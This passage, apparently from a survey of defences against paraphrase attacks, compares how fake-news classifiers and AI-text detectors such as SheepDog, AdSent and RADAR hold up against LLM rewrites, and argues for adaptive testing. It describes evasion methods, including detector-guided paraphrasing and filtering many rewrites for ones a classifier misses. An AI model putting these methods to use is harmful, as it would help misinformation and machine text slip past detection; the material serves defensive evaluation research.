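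The gap was large on GossipCop, which has a larger test set of 1,584 articles. On the neutral rewrites, AdSent's F1 was 78.3 and SheepDog's was 39.6, because SheepDog labelled 93% of the real articles fake. DeBERTa, which had no special defence, scored 70.4. SheepDog's low score is surprising because it had trained on neutral rewrites by GPT-3.5. Llama's style alone can't explain the score, since SheepDog still scored 70.6 when Llama had made the real articles negative and the fake ones positive. Whatever the cause, a classifier trained to withstand one set of rewrites can do worse on another set than a classifier with no defence.

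Tahmasebi and colleagues had a misinformation expert compare 30 rewrites with their originals. All ten neutral rewrites kept the facts, but only 70% of the negative ones did. In the others, Llama had often changed quotations to fit the tone. Ten articles are too few to rule out a substantial error rate for neutral rewrites. If Llama changed the facts in one neutral rewrite in ten, a sample of ten would contain no errors about 35% of the time.

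The simplification defence that Bethany and colleagues tried on fact-checking systems also rewrites a text before classifying it. Rewriting makes sense when the label depends on what a text claims, because it can preserve the claim, but it is a poor defence for AI-text detectors, whose label depends on who wrote the text. When Shill and Nandi had Fast-DetectGPT score five paraphrases of each text instead of the text itself, AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered texts, and from 0.96 to 0.77 when the machine texts were already paraphrases. The extra rewriting had replaced much of the evidence about the original author with the paraphraser's style.

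### Limiting queries and hiding scores

A platform can also hide its classifier's scores, which makes the classifier harder to probe without changing it. An attacker then cannot run TREPAT against it directly or train a paraphraser as RADAR does, because both methods rely on small changes in the score.

Limiting queries reduces the number of rewrites an attacker can test. Suppose each rewrite has an independent 5% chance of getting through. An attacker then succeeds at least once 92% of the time with 50 attempts, 40% with ten and 14% with three. But attackers can open more accounts, and they can infer the verdict from whether a post stays online, even if the platform never announces it.

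Hiding a classifier's scores and limiting queries don't help against a single unguided paraphrase, which needs no queries. An attacker can also develop an attack on a substitute classifier. When Cheng and colleagues used one public detector to guide Llama 3's word choices, detection rates also fell for detectors that hadn't been used as guides. The paraphraser that Ranganath and Ramesh trained also worked against other detectors. Hidden scores and query limits are therefore most useful against attacks that have to learn the quirks of one classifier.

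### Testing against an attacker who adapts

Most of the defences above were tested on paraphrases written without knowledge of the defence. Real attackers can adapt. If a classifier has learned to handle DIPPER, for example, they can switch to Llama 3, or generate many rewrites and keep those that the classifier misses. A defence can do very well on a fixed set of paraphrases just because none of them exploit its remaining weaknesses.

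In an adaptive test, researchers complete the defence and stop training the classifier, then give an attacker realistic access to the whole system to search for rewrites that defeat it. For AdSent, the attacker would look for fake articles that pass as real after Llama has made them neutral. For the style-based detectors, the attacker would choose rewrites whose style vectors are far from all known examples. People would then need to check that the successful rewrites still deserve their original labels.

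RADAR scored 0.922 against its own paraphraser, which had learned to fool the detector. The detector had been training on that paraphraser's output all along, so the test was not a fair one. A fair test would use a new attacker that starts after the detector has stopped learning.

Cheng and colleagues used the trained RADAR classifier to guide Llama 3's choice of words. Unguided paraphrases had raised RADAR's AUC, which made its training look very successful. Guided paraphrases lowered the AUC below its value for the original texts, and RADAR caught only 3.1% of them at a 1% false positive rate. This is a severe test because the attacker had full access to RADAR's scores, but RADAR is public, so anyone can have that access.

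Ranganath and Ramesh's paraphraser, which they trained against several finished detectors, also escaped detection almost every time. Zhao and colleagues' test with GPT-5.1 is useful evidence of how the retrained classifier handles an unfamiliar rewriter, but GPT-5.1 received no feedback from that classifier. The published tests of SheepDog, AdSent and the paraphrase-reversal method also used rewrites that nobody had tuned against the finished system, so it is unknown how well these three would withstand an adaptive attacker.
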